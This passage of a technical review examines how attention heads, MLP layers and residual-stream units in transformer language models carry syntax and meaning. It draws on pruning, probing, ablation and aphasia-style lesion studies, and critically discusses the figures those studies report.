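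They then removed heads from all layers together, starting with those that seemed least important. Let $\xi_h$ be 1 when head $h$ is active and 0 when it is removed. Their importance score estimates how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a change in $\xi_h$, averaged over examples $x$:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that. Many heads that can be removed individually therefore cannot all be removed together, perhaps because other heads compensate when only one is missing.

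Later theoretical work suggests that a model can easily have both specialised and spare heads. In the simplified mathematical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), pruning can remove all but about one head per hidden feature in the data, at least with two modified forms of softmax. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing relations among heads reduces interference until each head becomes too small to represent its share.

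The pruning results provide little direct evidence about grammar. BLEU counts matching words and phrases, so a wrong verb ending barely lowers a translation's score, and a model can often judge whether one sentence follows from another without a full parse. To find out whether a head carries syntax, researchers have to measure grammatical performance after removing it.

### What a head could extract from its input

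A head might fail to follow the syntax tree because the vectors it receives lack the necessary information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, tested this with a probe of exactly the same form as an attention head. It has a query matrix and a key matrix of the usual size, which start at random values and learn from annotated trees. If $w_{ij}$ is the resulting attention weight between words $i$ and $j$, the probe gives a tree $a$ the probability

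$$q(a) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j) \in a'} w_{ij}}$$

where the sum covers all possible trees for the sentence. A tree is thus probable if the weights are high along all of its links.

Pimentel and colleagues measured how much information about a sentence's syntax tree the probe could recover, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits about its tree on average, and the probe extracted 28.0 of them, or 90%, from layer 7 of multilingual BERT. It extracted 82% from the best layer of RoBERTa and 89% from the best layer of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, but far less from an untrained transformer. A version of the probe with identical query and key matrices, which resembles Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, recovered only 23 bits,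 so earlier work may have underestimated how much syntax is available to attention.

The researchers then replaced the probe's weights with those of BERT's own heads, and none came close to reproducing a syntax tree. A head's input contains nearly all the information it would need to do so, but the probe shows only what a head could learn to extract. BERT's own heads may actually extract much less.

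Different heads may still handle different parts of the syntax, even though no single head captures the whole tree. Clark and colleagues trained a probe to combine the attention weights of all the heads, and it found 77% of governors. The probe also used GloVe word vectors to decide which heads to rely on for each pair of words, so some of its success comes from the words themselves. But it did much better than both a network that had only the word vectors and the distance between the words, and the same probe applied to a BERT with random weights above the embeddings.

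A model could also use syntax without any head attending directly between words linked in the syntax tree. Lasri and colleagues found that much of the information about a subject's grammatical number reached the verb through other words. Scoring heads by their most attended word would miss this indirect route.

A head's own matrices do not fully determine what it attends to. Ravishankar and colleagues trained multilingual BERT to parse sentences, updating different matrices in different runs. They measured how many syntactic links in English sentences they could recover from the best single head, ignoring the direction of the links.

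| Matrices trained | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47% |
| Value only | 64% |
| Query and key only | 65% |
| All | 71% |

Linking each word to its neighbour recovers 36%. The value matrices play no part in calculating a head's own attention weights, yet training them helped almost as much as training the query and key matrices. They can have this effect because they change the vectors that later layers receive. A tree-like attention pattern in an upper layer may therefore depend largely on what earlier layers added to the residual stream.

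### Damaging the heads that follow syntax

In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads, damaged heads, and gave the models a grammar test. They studied three decoder-only models (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B) and compared their head scores with those of BERT-large.

They scored heads on two kinds of path through a parse tree. In their annotation scheme, Universal Dependencies, the sentence "He sat on the chair" has a link from "sat" to "chair" and another from "chair" to "on".

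- A single-hop path is one link, such as the one between "sat" and "chair".
- A multi-hop path is a chain of two or three links that they treat as a direct connection between its ends. The chain from "sat" through "chair" to "on" connects "sat" with "on".

Words in decoder-only models can't attend to later words, so a pair counted as a success whenever the later word attended most to the earlier one.

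Sashida and colleagues propose that models use both single-link paths and multi-hop paths, which linguists don't treat as basic units. Whether a path counts as multi-hop depends partly on the annotation scheme. In the scheme that Clark and colleagues used, "on" depends directly on "sat", so the path between them is a single link.

Distance is a more serious complication. Prepositions often come right after the word they attach to, so the researchers scored the heads again, leaving out cases where the two words were adjacent. The table gives the accuracy of the best attention head in GPT-2 XL, with "head of an investment firm" as the example for nouns.

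| Pair of words | Path | All pairs | Non-adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat – chair | Single-hop | 40.5% | 40.7% |
| sat – on | Multi-hop | 71.1% | 56.6% |
| head – firm | Single-hop | 42.3% | 42.6% |
| head – of | Multi-hop | 76.4% | 37.3% |

The researchers' conclusion that the main patterns persist holds for verbs but not for nouns, where the multi-hop path loses its advantage. Some of the heads that score best on multi-hop paths may therefore mostly attend to the previous word.

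For the damage experiment, they ranked GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads by their scores on the "sat – chair" and "sat – on" paths and took the top 10% from each list. They didn't remove these heads but flattened their attention, so that each one copied from earlier words indiscriminately. Decoder-only models often put a lot of attention on the first token whatever it is, much as BERT does with its separator. The researchers left that weight, $\alpha_i$, unchanged so that disrupting this habit wouldn't distort the results. With the first token numbered 0, the new weights at position $i$ are

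$$A'_{i0} = \alpha_i, \qquad A'_{ij} = \frac{1 - \alpha_i}{i} \quad \text{for } 1 \le j \le i$$

They measured the effect on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, whose passages are designed so that the final sentence alone is not enough to predict the last word.

| Heads flattened in GPT-2 XL | Drop on BLiMP | Drop on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for single-hop path | 1.35 points | 4.70 points |
| Top 10% for multi-hop path | 4.81 points | 25.17 points |
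| Both sets together | 7.11 points | 32.99 points |

The combined set probably had a larger effect than either list alone partly because it contains more heads. But every set, including the combined one, caused a larger drop than flattening the same number of randomly chosen heads, so head scores identify heads that matter more than average in GPT-2 XL.

The pattern was similar for most other relations and models, with two main exceptions. In Llama 3 8B, the difference in effect between flattening the selected heads and flattening random ones was smaller on LAMBADA. For loosely attached clauses, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing", flattening the selected heads did no more damage than flattening random ones.

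### Why does LAMBADA suffer more than BLiMP?

Flattening the multi-hop heads lowered LAMBADA scores by about five times as many points as it lowered grammar test scores. If the selected heads mainly carried syntax, one might expect the grammar scores to fall most.

However, the two scales aren't comparable. Guessing scores 50% on BLiMP and almost nothing on LAMBADA, where the model has to choose one word from its whole vocabulary. The slightly smaller GPT-2 large scores 81.5% on BLiMP, so it could lose only about 32 points before doing no better than guessing. Unlike LAMBADA, BLiMP also uses minimal pairs, whose two sentences share most of their words, so damage that makes both less probable may not change which one the model prefers.

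Flattening also disrupts a head more in long texts. Suppose a head puts 0.4 of its attention on the first token, and flattening spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the remaining positions. At the sixth token, each of the five remaining positions gets 0.12, so the relevant word still contributes noticeably. At the eightieth token, each of the 79 remaining positions gets less than 0.01. BLiMP sentences are short and LAMBADA passages run to several sentences, so the same ablation destroys more of a head's function on LAMBADA even if the head does the same thing in both.

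Predicting the last word of a passage requires grammar as well as context, so some of the loss on LAMBADA may be syntactic. But the heads may also carry information that has little to do with syntax. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no test of meaning that matches BLiMP in length and scoring. If the heads specifically carried the link between verbs and prepositional phrases, the damage should also be concentrated in the grammatical patterns that depend on that link. Sashida and colleagues plot results for each BLiMP pattern, but report only that the difference between the two sets of heads varies and is not always pronounced.

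### What heads transfer besides structure

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what kinds of information move between words in ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first measured how much information each of 800 words carries without context. For each word, they asked 150 questions, such as one about its gender, and calculated how far the word shifted the model's answers from the average. Specific words like "Newton" shifted the answers more than general ones like "he".

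They then put each word into the same 128 sentence templates. The vectors of less informative words varied more across templates, which suggests that these words take in more information from their context, while informative words mostly provide it.

The transfer also depended on whether two words matched. Cho and colleagues gave the model two words separated by a comma, saved the second word's vector, and inserted it into other prompts to measure how much the first word had changed the vector's effect. In Llama 3.2-1B, male names changed "he" more than "she", and nouns for people and animals changed "who" more than "which". Nouns also affected "is" and "are" differently depending on whether they were singular or plural.

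The last contrast resembles agreement, but two words separated by a comma have no subject or verb phrase, so the model was matching properties of words without needing a syntax tree. The same matching would produce the right verb in "The keys are" but could produce the wrong one when another noun comes between subject and verb. The saved vectors had also passed through MLP layers, so attention alone doesn't account for the size of the effect.

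To connect these effects to individual heads, the researchers split each head's matrices into simpler pieces with singular value decomposition. Before scaling, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes a sum:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(q_m \cdot x_i)(k_m \cdot x_j)$$

Each direction $q_m$ responds to a feature of the word that receives information, and its partner $k_m$ responds to a feature of the word that supplies it. $\lambda_m$ sets the pair's weight. A similar decomposition of the value and output matrices gives directions that control how strongly the head copies from each word.

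In one head in layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, one pair of directions responds to holidays and seasonal events. It makes "pumpkin" attend to an earlier "Halloween", so that the vector for "pumpkin" can take on the holiday sense. Setting the $\lambda_m$ of this pair to zero weakened that attention. Another pair in the same head responds to places and to phrases such as "from" followed by a location.

A language model wrote these descriptions, and the researchers warn that such methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. The effect of changing $\lambda_m$ is better evidence that the holiday pair does what its description suggests. The results of ablating whole heads can also be hard to interpret. For example, flattening this head would disrupt its responses to both holidays and places, even if researchers had selected it for only one of them.

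## What do the MLP layers and single units contribute?

MLP layers can use the information attention has brought to a position to make some continuations more likely, but they can't move information between words. They are also the largest part of GPT-2, so they have the most room to store what the model has learned about words.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP layer works like a memory in which the model looks things up. Without its constant terms, the layer computes

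$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

As before, the keys $k_i$ are the rows of the first matrix and the values $v_i$ are the columns of the second, with the nonlinear function $f$ applied between the two. Each key-value pair is a neuron. If the vector $x$ at some position points in a similar direction to $k_i$, the activation $m_i$ is large and the layer adds a large multiple of $v_i$ to the residual stream.

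Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most, and graduate students described what these had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key and labelled each pattern as shallow or semantic. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text that ended in the word "substitutes", which is a shallow pattern. A key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows even when the wording had little in common, which is a semantic pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16.

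This only weakly supports the claim that models process grammar before meaning, because the students had no label for a grammatical pattern, such as text ending in a plural noun. "Shallow" mostly meant a repeated word or phrase, and "semantic" meant a shared topic.

Researchers can interpret a value by multiplying it by the output matrix, which gives a score for every vocabulary item. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used this to describe how one neuron changes the model's prediction. If $e_w$ is the output vector of word $w$, then

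$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

Suppose the term $m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i$ is 0.7 for "goes" and 0 for "go". Since $e^{0.7}$ is about 2, the neuron doubles the odds of "goes" against "go", unless later layers change them.

This time, graduate students examined the 30 highest-scoring words for each of 120 values from GPT-2 small, and they could also label a pattern as syntactic. The top words for one value included "drinks", "coffee" and "tea", and those for another included "which", "whose" and "whom". About 37% of the words fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. Most of the patterns were semantic, but this may partly reflect which patterns the students could recognise. The researchers point out that some, such as a list of negative polarity items, are hard to spot without a background in linguistics.

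Researchers still interpret neurons this way. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares neurons with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's vectors into interpretable features. But a layer's output usually combines many neurons. In the 2020 experiments, a typical text activated 10 to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the whole layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron. The top-ranked words of individual neurons are therefore a poor guide to what the layer does.

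### Building words and phrases

An MLP layer can't bring information from other positions into a vector, but it can change how much each word already mixed into that vector contributes. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) measured this change in 13 models, including BERT and GPT-2. They split each position's vector into contributions from the tokens in the text and compared the sizes of these contributions before and after each step.

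Suppose GPT-2 splits "studies" into "stud" and "ies", and the vector at "ies" after attention is (2, 1). The 2 comes from "ies" and the 1 from "stud", so "stud" supplies a third of the total. An MLP layer that responds only to the second number might output (0, 1), which comes entirely from "stud".

Pairs like this were among those the MLP layers strengthened most. Others included "stud" with "ies" and "begin" with "ning" in GPT-2's first layer, "rather" with "than" in its third, and "soap" with "opera" in BERT's first. How often words occur together doesn't explain the effect, because the correlation between the two in BERT was only 0.06 to 0.14.

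Much of this effect disappears when the model adds the MLP output to the existing vector. In the example, the result is (2, 2), so the share of "stud" rises from a third to a half instead of to the whole. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the existing vector was more than twice as long as the MLP output in most layers. Layer normalisation cancels more of the change because it tends to give low weights to the few dimensions where the MLP output has unusually large values. When the researchers ignored the 1% of dimensions with the lowest weights, the measured effect of the MLP layers fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2, on a scale where 0 means no change.

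Joining fragments into words and words into fixed phrases has more to do with vocabulary than with sentence structure. Researchers have to switch off some MLP neurons to find out whether they also help with agreement.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Much of the interest in MLP neurons comes from research on facts. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues located facts more accurately in MLP weights than in attention weights. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues claimed that a fact such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada depends on two to five "knowledge neurons", typically in a model's top layers. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same method to look for grammar. Two of them, Niu and Penn, also co-wrote the 2022 critique of the pipeline claim.

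The search gives each neuron a score based on how the probability $P$ of the right word changes as the neuron's activation $w$ rises from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$:

$$\alpha = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\gamma = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

Because only one neuron changes, the score equals the probability lost when that neuron is set to zero. The procedure then adjusts a threshold until two to five neurons remain, so the small number of neurons is partly a result of the procedure itself.

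The researchers applied the search to BERT using sentences like "Carl cures those horses", in which the determiner has to match the noun. The search picked out the same neuron, in the tenth of the twelve layers, for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". It picked out another neuron, in the eleventh layer, for most combinations with "this" or "that".

Switching off the plural neuron made plural determiners less likely, including "two" and "several", which weren't part of the search. It also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together and don't store a grammatical rule.

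The damage rarely changed BERT's choice between the two determiners. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%, and by only 2.0 to 2.7 points on three related test sets. Whether a single neuron is found for each grammatical number also depends on which word BERT has to predict. When BERT had to predict the noun from the determiner, the researchers listed more than twenty neurons each for singular and plural nouns.

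Facts and agreement scored similarly on several measures of localisation, and the neurons for both were in the top layers. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that syntax is stored in lower layers than meaning, and suggest that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts. But the search may favour the top layers regardless of the type of information, because neurons there add their values to the residual stream just before the model makes its prediction. In that case, the shared location would be weak evidence for either conclusion.

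Niu and colleagues also tried ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing MLP weights. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it continued "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The model then also wrote "The authors near the dancers is", but it still used plural verbs after "The pilots near the taxi drivers". The edit changed what follows "The authors" without changing the rule for agreement. Edits to facts were similarly narrow. After an edit that made the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

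Later evidence suggests a partial split between grammar and facts. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that can perform a task when researchers ablate everything else. In five models, they found circuits for five "formal" tasks, such as agreement, and five "functional" ones, which involve abilities such as reasoning and recalling facts. The formal circuits had little in common with the functional ones or with each other. However, a circuit for one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits showed the reverse. The researchers count word meaning as formal, so this split is not between syntax and semantics.

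### Damaging 1% of the neurons

In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found a clearer division within the MLP layers. SiLU, the nonlinear function in many current models, shrinks negative inputs but doesn't remove them, so −1 becomes about −0.27. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, Kong and colleagues took the 1% of neurons whose distribution of inputs to this function differs most from a bell curve, and set only their negative inputs to zero.

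As a control, they did the same to neurons at the other end of the ranking until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen by the same amount. This required damaging 20 to 50% of each layer's neurons, depending on the model. Damaging the 1% lowered scores on BLiMP and on Marvin and Linzen's minimal pairs much more than damaging the larger group.

In Llama, the pattern reversed on seven of eight tests of science, common sense, reading and similar abilities. Across all eight, damaging the 1% raised the error rate by about 4 points, and damaging the larger group raised it by about 11. With the 1% damaged, the model was especially bad at predicting determiners, auxiliaries and punctuation in ordinary text, but not nouns or verbs.

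This is a double dissociation within the MLP layers, so they can't be a uniform store of facts or word meanings. It separates grammar from knowledge and reasoning, but not necessarily from semantics, because none of the eight tests measures word similarity, paraphrase or semantic roles. The damage to grammar was greatest in the early layers, whereas Niu and colleagues found their agreement neurons near the top. The two methods evidently detect different contributions to grammar.

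*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 5,228 neurons linked to parts of speech, 1.1% of the total, changed the word class of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases on average. This large effect is hard to interpret because many sentences can continue with either a noun or an adjective, so a change of word class is not necessarily a grammatical error.

### Units in the residual stream

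Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, searched the residual stream instead of the neurons inside MLP layers. They define a unit as one number in the stream after a particular layer. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and a stream of 3,072 numbers, so it has 86,016 units. The researchers tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 BLiMP patterns.

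For each pattern, they recorded the size of every unit's activation, ignoring its sign, at the last token of each sentence. They then compared grammatical sentences ($G$) with ungrammatical ones ($U$) using Welch's t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_G - \bar{a}_U}{\sqrt{s_G^2/n + s_U^2/n}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the mean size of the activation, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of sentences in each group. The researchers kept the 1% of units with the highest values, which is 860 units in Llama. When they ran the search separately on each half of the sentence pairs, the two lists shared 63 to 95% of their units, depending on the pattern, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

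They then set the selected units to zero and measured accuracy on pairs they had not used in the search. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The drop varied widely between models. Gemma 3 4B lost 20.91 points and Mistral 7B lost 12.72, while four others lost between 3.92 and 5.54. DeepSeek LLM 7B lost 0.76, less than the average for random units. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss is 3.9 points.

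The advantage over random units also shrinks in two of the researchers' checks.

| Treatment | Average loss, selected units | Average loss, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% of units set to zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% of units set to zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1% of units set to an average activation | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

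At 5%, damaging random units does nearly as much harm as damaging the selected ones. When the selected units were damaged, performance did not fall significantly more on patterns with more consistent lists of units. The researchers report how damaging each set of units affects performance on the pattern used to find it, but not on other patterns or tests of meaning. The results therefore show that the selected units matter for grammar in most of the models, but not that they matter only for grammar.

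### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 patterns, so these models don't seem to have general-purpose syntax units. But agreement does look like a real category. The table shows the average percentage of units that two patterns share.

| Type of agreement | With the same type | With other types of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
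| Determiner and noun ("those horses") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb ("the boy goes") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("many girls", "themselves") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

By contrast, patterns involving quantifiers shared 2.1% of their units with each other, slightly less than they shared with unrelated patterns. In Gemma, English agreement patterns shared about 10% of their units with Russian ones and 2% with Chinese ones.

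To check that the agreement units respond to grammar, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, and they conclude that the agreement units primarily capture syntax.

The figures don't support this very well. An overlap of 13.3% is higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammar, and only slightly below the 15.3% overlap between pronoun agreement and other kinds of agreement. Some of the shared units may respond to an unexpected word, whether or not it breaks a grammatical rule.

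### Why a unit doesn't belong to one part

The residual stream is a running sum, so after layer 20 each of its units contains a starting value from the embeddings, 20 additions from attention and 20 from the MLP layers. Setting a unit to zero removes all of these at once. If accuracy falls, the model needed something in that unit, but the experiment can't show whether it came from the embeddings, attention or an MLP layer.

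The selected units may also include the same information several times, because a unit whose activation differs between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences after layer 10 will often still differ after layer 11.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore also searched the outputs of attention and the MLP layers before the model adds them to the stream. Most of the top units for agreement were in MLP outputs, while most of those for binding, negative polarity items and clauses with a gap were in attention outputs. They suggest that MLP layers are more involved in local links and attention in long-distance ones. Exceptions included a polarity pattern involving questions, which had one of the highest shares of MLP units.

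This result suggests where a violation becomes detectable, but it doesn't show where the model stores the rule. An MLP unit can react to "The keys is" only because attention has already brought information about "keys" to a later position. The study also doesn't report ablations of these units, so the split is based on how the units respond and not on whether the model needs them.

The units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers, and those for polarity items in the first ones. Few were in the middle layers, where probes usually recover syntax best. Both findings can hold because a sentence's structure can be readable in one layer while the difference between a correct and an incorrect sentence is largest in another. The depth of such units also varies between models. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) reports that MLP neurons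 that track phrases and sentences are mainly in later layers in Llama and GLM, but in early layers in Gemma.

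## What fails when embeddings, attention and MLP layers are each damaged?

To compare embeddings, attention and MLP layers directly, researchers have to damage each one in the same models and score the results on the same tests. Roll and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, but they damaged only attention and the MLP layers, not the embeddings.

### Seven matrices in five models

The study used five versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo with about a billion parameters each. The researchers zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100% of one of the seven weight matrices in one layer at a time, and the undamaged models served as a fifth severity level. The 20 prompts included the question "Do you cut grass with an axe?" and requests to describe a happy childhood memory, pick the animal with a mane from six options and repeat the word "catastrophe". The damaged models produced 112,426 scored responses.

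The scores come from the Text Aphasia Battery, a checklist of 21 symptoms adapted from clinical tests for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The symptoms fall into five categories: semantic (such as unclear meaning), syntactic (such as missing function words), fluency, phonology, and "other", which covers repetition, set phrases and straying off topic. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labels each symptom as present or absent.

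When Roll and colleagues asked a Gemma model to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl, zeroing the key matrix in layer 12 made it repeat that the boy was pushing the girl. Zeroing the gate matrix in layer 0 left only the word "the", again and again. Zeroing the up matrix in layer 8 produced grammatical sentences with almost no content, such as "The boy has a thing." Damage to a value matrix led to fragments like "I regreted me down left me forgot". In these examples, damage to either attention or the MLP layers can ruin the grammar.

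### A reliable but small difference

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP damage and in 56.8% after attention damage. The average number of symptoms per response was also similar, at 1.45 and 1.35.

To find out whether the two kinds of damage cause different symptoms, the researchers compared models with the same layer damaged to the same severity. If $r_k$ is the percentage of responses with symptom $k$, the distance between the two profiles is

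$$\delta = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{21} \left(r_k^{\text{MLP}} - r_k^{\text{attention}}\right)^2}$$

This distance was 3.73 points across all severities and 8.05 points when they zeroed whole matrices. The table shows the six symptoms that differed most.

| Symptom | Category | Extra frequency after MLP damage | Significant after correction for 21 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | Semantic | 2.72 points | Yes |
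| Straying off topic | Other | 1.36 points | No |
| Set phrases | Other | 1.05 points | No |
| False starts | Fluency | 0.98 points | Yes |
| Repetition | Other | 0.86 points | No |
| Short, simplified utterances | Syntactic | 0.79 points | No |

Squaring 2.72 gives 7.4, more than half of 3.73 squared (13.9), so most of the difference in profile is in how often the meaning is unclear. Roll and colleagues also write that attention damage disproportionately impairs phonology and fluency. The table doesn't support this for fluency, because false starts were more common after MLP damage.

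Good evidence supports a real difference between MLP and attention damage. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division into MLP and attention matrices gave the largest distance. The distance was still 3.25 points when the researchers compared responses of similar length, and 3.21 when they removed differences in the total number of symptoms. Simple counts, such as how often words repeat, also differed between the two kinds of damage.

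The difference is small, though, about the same size as the typical effect of raising the severity by one level. A classifier that used the symptoms to predict whether attention or an MLP layer was damaged was right 55% of the time on a model it hadn't been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

Undamaged models also show many of these symptoms, so the figures of 59.4% and 56.8% greatly overstate what the damage caused. On prompts that ask for connected text, the average semantic symptom appeared in 4.3% of responses from damaged models and 4.4% from intact ones. The figures were 1.3% and 1.1% for syntactic symptoms, and 33.4% and 32.3% for the "other" category. These models always chose the most probable next token, which tends to make small models repeat themselves. The averages for damaged models also include many mild lesions, such as the loss of a quarter of one matrix in a late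 layer.

### How much depends on the scorer?

Human experts had checked Gemini's use of the battery on 561 texts, but other automatic scorers gave partly different results. A smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of individual judgements. Most symptoms are rare, so two scorers can agree often just by both marking them absent. Cohen's κ corrects for this, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.46 overall and ranged from 0.07 to 0.66 for the four symptoms in the table that Gemma also scored. A Qwen model agreed with Gemini hardly more often than expected by chance (κ = 0.03).

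In one comparison of key-matrix damage with MLP damage, scores from Gemma and Gemini gave similar distances, 9.86 and 9.16 points. But the two sets of symptom differences had a cosine similarity of −0.38, so the scores tended to conflict on which symptoms were more common after which kind of damage. When the researchers kept only the 11 most reliably scored symptoms, the distance fell to 1.54 points and was no longer quite significant (p = 0.052). The evidence that the two kinds of damage differ is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they differ.

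The amount of damage is also hard to compare across components, because the number of weights removed is a poor measure of it. In the first 13 layers of Gemma, the gate matrices have 103.5 million weights and the key matrices only 3.8 million, so the same severity removes 27 times as many weights from the gate matrices. Yet zeroing all the key matrices in these layers cut responses to about a tenth of their length, while zeroing 3.8 million weights chosen at random left the length unchanged.

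### Does the difference separate syntax from meaning?

Although MLP damage mainly makes the meaning less clear, a smaller test by Roll and colleagues is evidence against a split in which MLP layers hold meaning and attention holds syntax. They gave Qwen 2.5 3B 70 items on syntax and semantics and zeroed 75% of the key, gate or up matrix in layer 7, 18 or 28. Damaging the MLP's gate matrix in layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 points on syntax and 30.0 points on semantics. Damaging the key or up matrix had little effect.

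Damaging an MLP matrix thus hurt both syntax and semantics, and syntax more. Averaged over the three layers, gate damage lowered syntax scores by 17.5 points and semantic scores by 10.0. These are a third of the losses at layer 7, so damage at the other two layers had no net effect. A fall of 52.5 points would take even a perfect score on minimal pairs below the 50% expected from guessing. With so few items, one matrix in one layer and scores this low, the check can't establish that syntax depends more on the gate than semantics does. It does make a simple division between MLP layers for meaning and attention for syntax look unlikely.

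Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, also found that MLP layers matter for syntax. They studied how an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model transforms sentences, for example from "The scientist discovered the formula" to "The formula was discovered by the scientist". They zeroed the output of one attention head or one MLP layer at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct next token $t^*$ fell:

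$$\Delta p^{(c)} = p_{\text{intact}}(t^* \mid s) - p_{\text{without } c}(t^* \mid s)$$

Here $c$ is the part they removed and $s$ is the text so far. They added up these falls and attributed 65% of the total to MLP layers and 35% to attention.

This division depends on how they removed the parts. They zeroed each MLP layer as a whole but removed attention one head at a time. If two heads both copy the information that the sentence is passive, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Michel and colleagues' results suggest that such redundancy is common, so the 35% share for attention may be too low.

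In Llama 3 8B, the MLP matrices hold about 81% of the weights in each layer, so attention contributes more per weight than the MLP layers do. Chen and colleagues' figures show that a model needs its MLP layers to produce the right syntactic form, but they didn't test meaning, so we can't tell from their figures whether MLP layers matter more for syntax than for semantics.

### Damage at different depths

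Roll and colleagues also compared symptoms across layers, using only the 75% and 100% damage levels. Syntactic symptoms, such as missing function words and missing word endings, were most common after damage to the earliest layers. Several semantic symptoms, including unclear meaning and invented words, came mostly from damage to the first half of the network. Phonological and fluency symptoms peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through the network. Damage to layers more than about 70% of the way through had almost no effect.

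The researchers find it surprising that syntax and meaning fail before the seemingly lower-level properties. They suggest that early layers do the essential work on syntax and meaning, while later ones handle how the text is put into words. A simpler possible explanation for the early peak is that every later layer works on what the early ones have added to the residual stream, so damage near the input has more opportunities to spread, whatever kind of information it affects. The researchers also rescaled each symptom's curve to run from its own lowest to its own highest value, so the peaks may rest on few responses. Across all the damaged models, the average syntactic symptom appeared in 1.1% of responses and the average phonological symptom in 0.2%.

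Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, got a different result for the earliest layers. They used a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers and asked it to name pictures and complete sentences. Instead of zeroing weights, they multiplied a random selection of the weights in one layer by random factors:

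$$w' = w(1 + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Damaging layers 8 to 20 caused the most semantic errors, while layers 1 to 5 were fairly robust. In both studies, semantic errors therefore came mainly from damage to the first half of the network, but the results differ for the layers closest to the input. The difference could come from the tasks, the type of damage or the size of the models. When Roll and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms.

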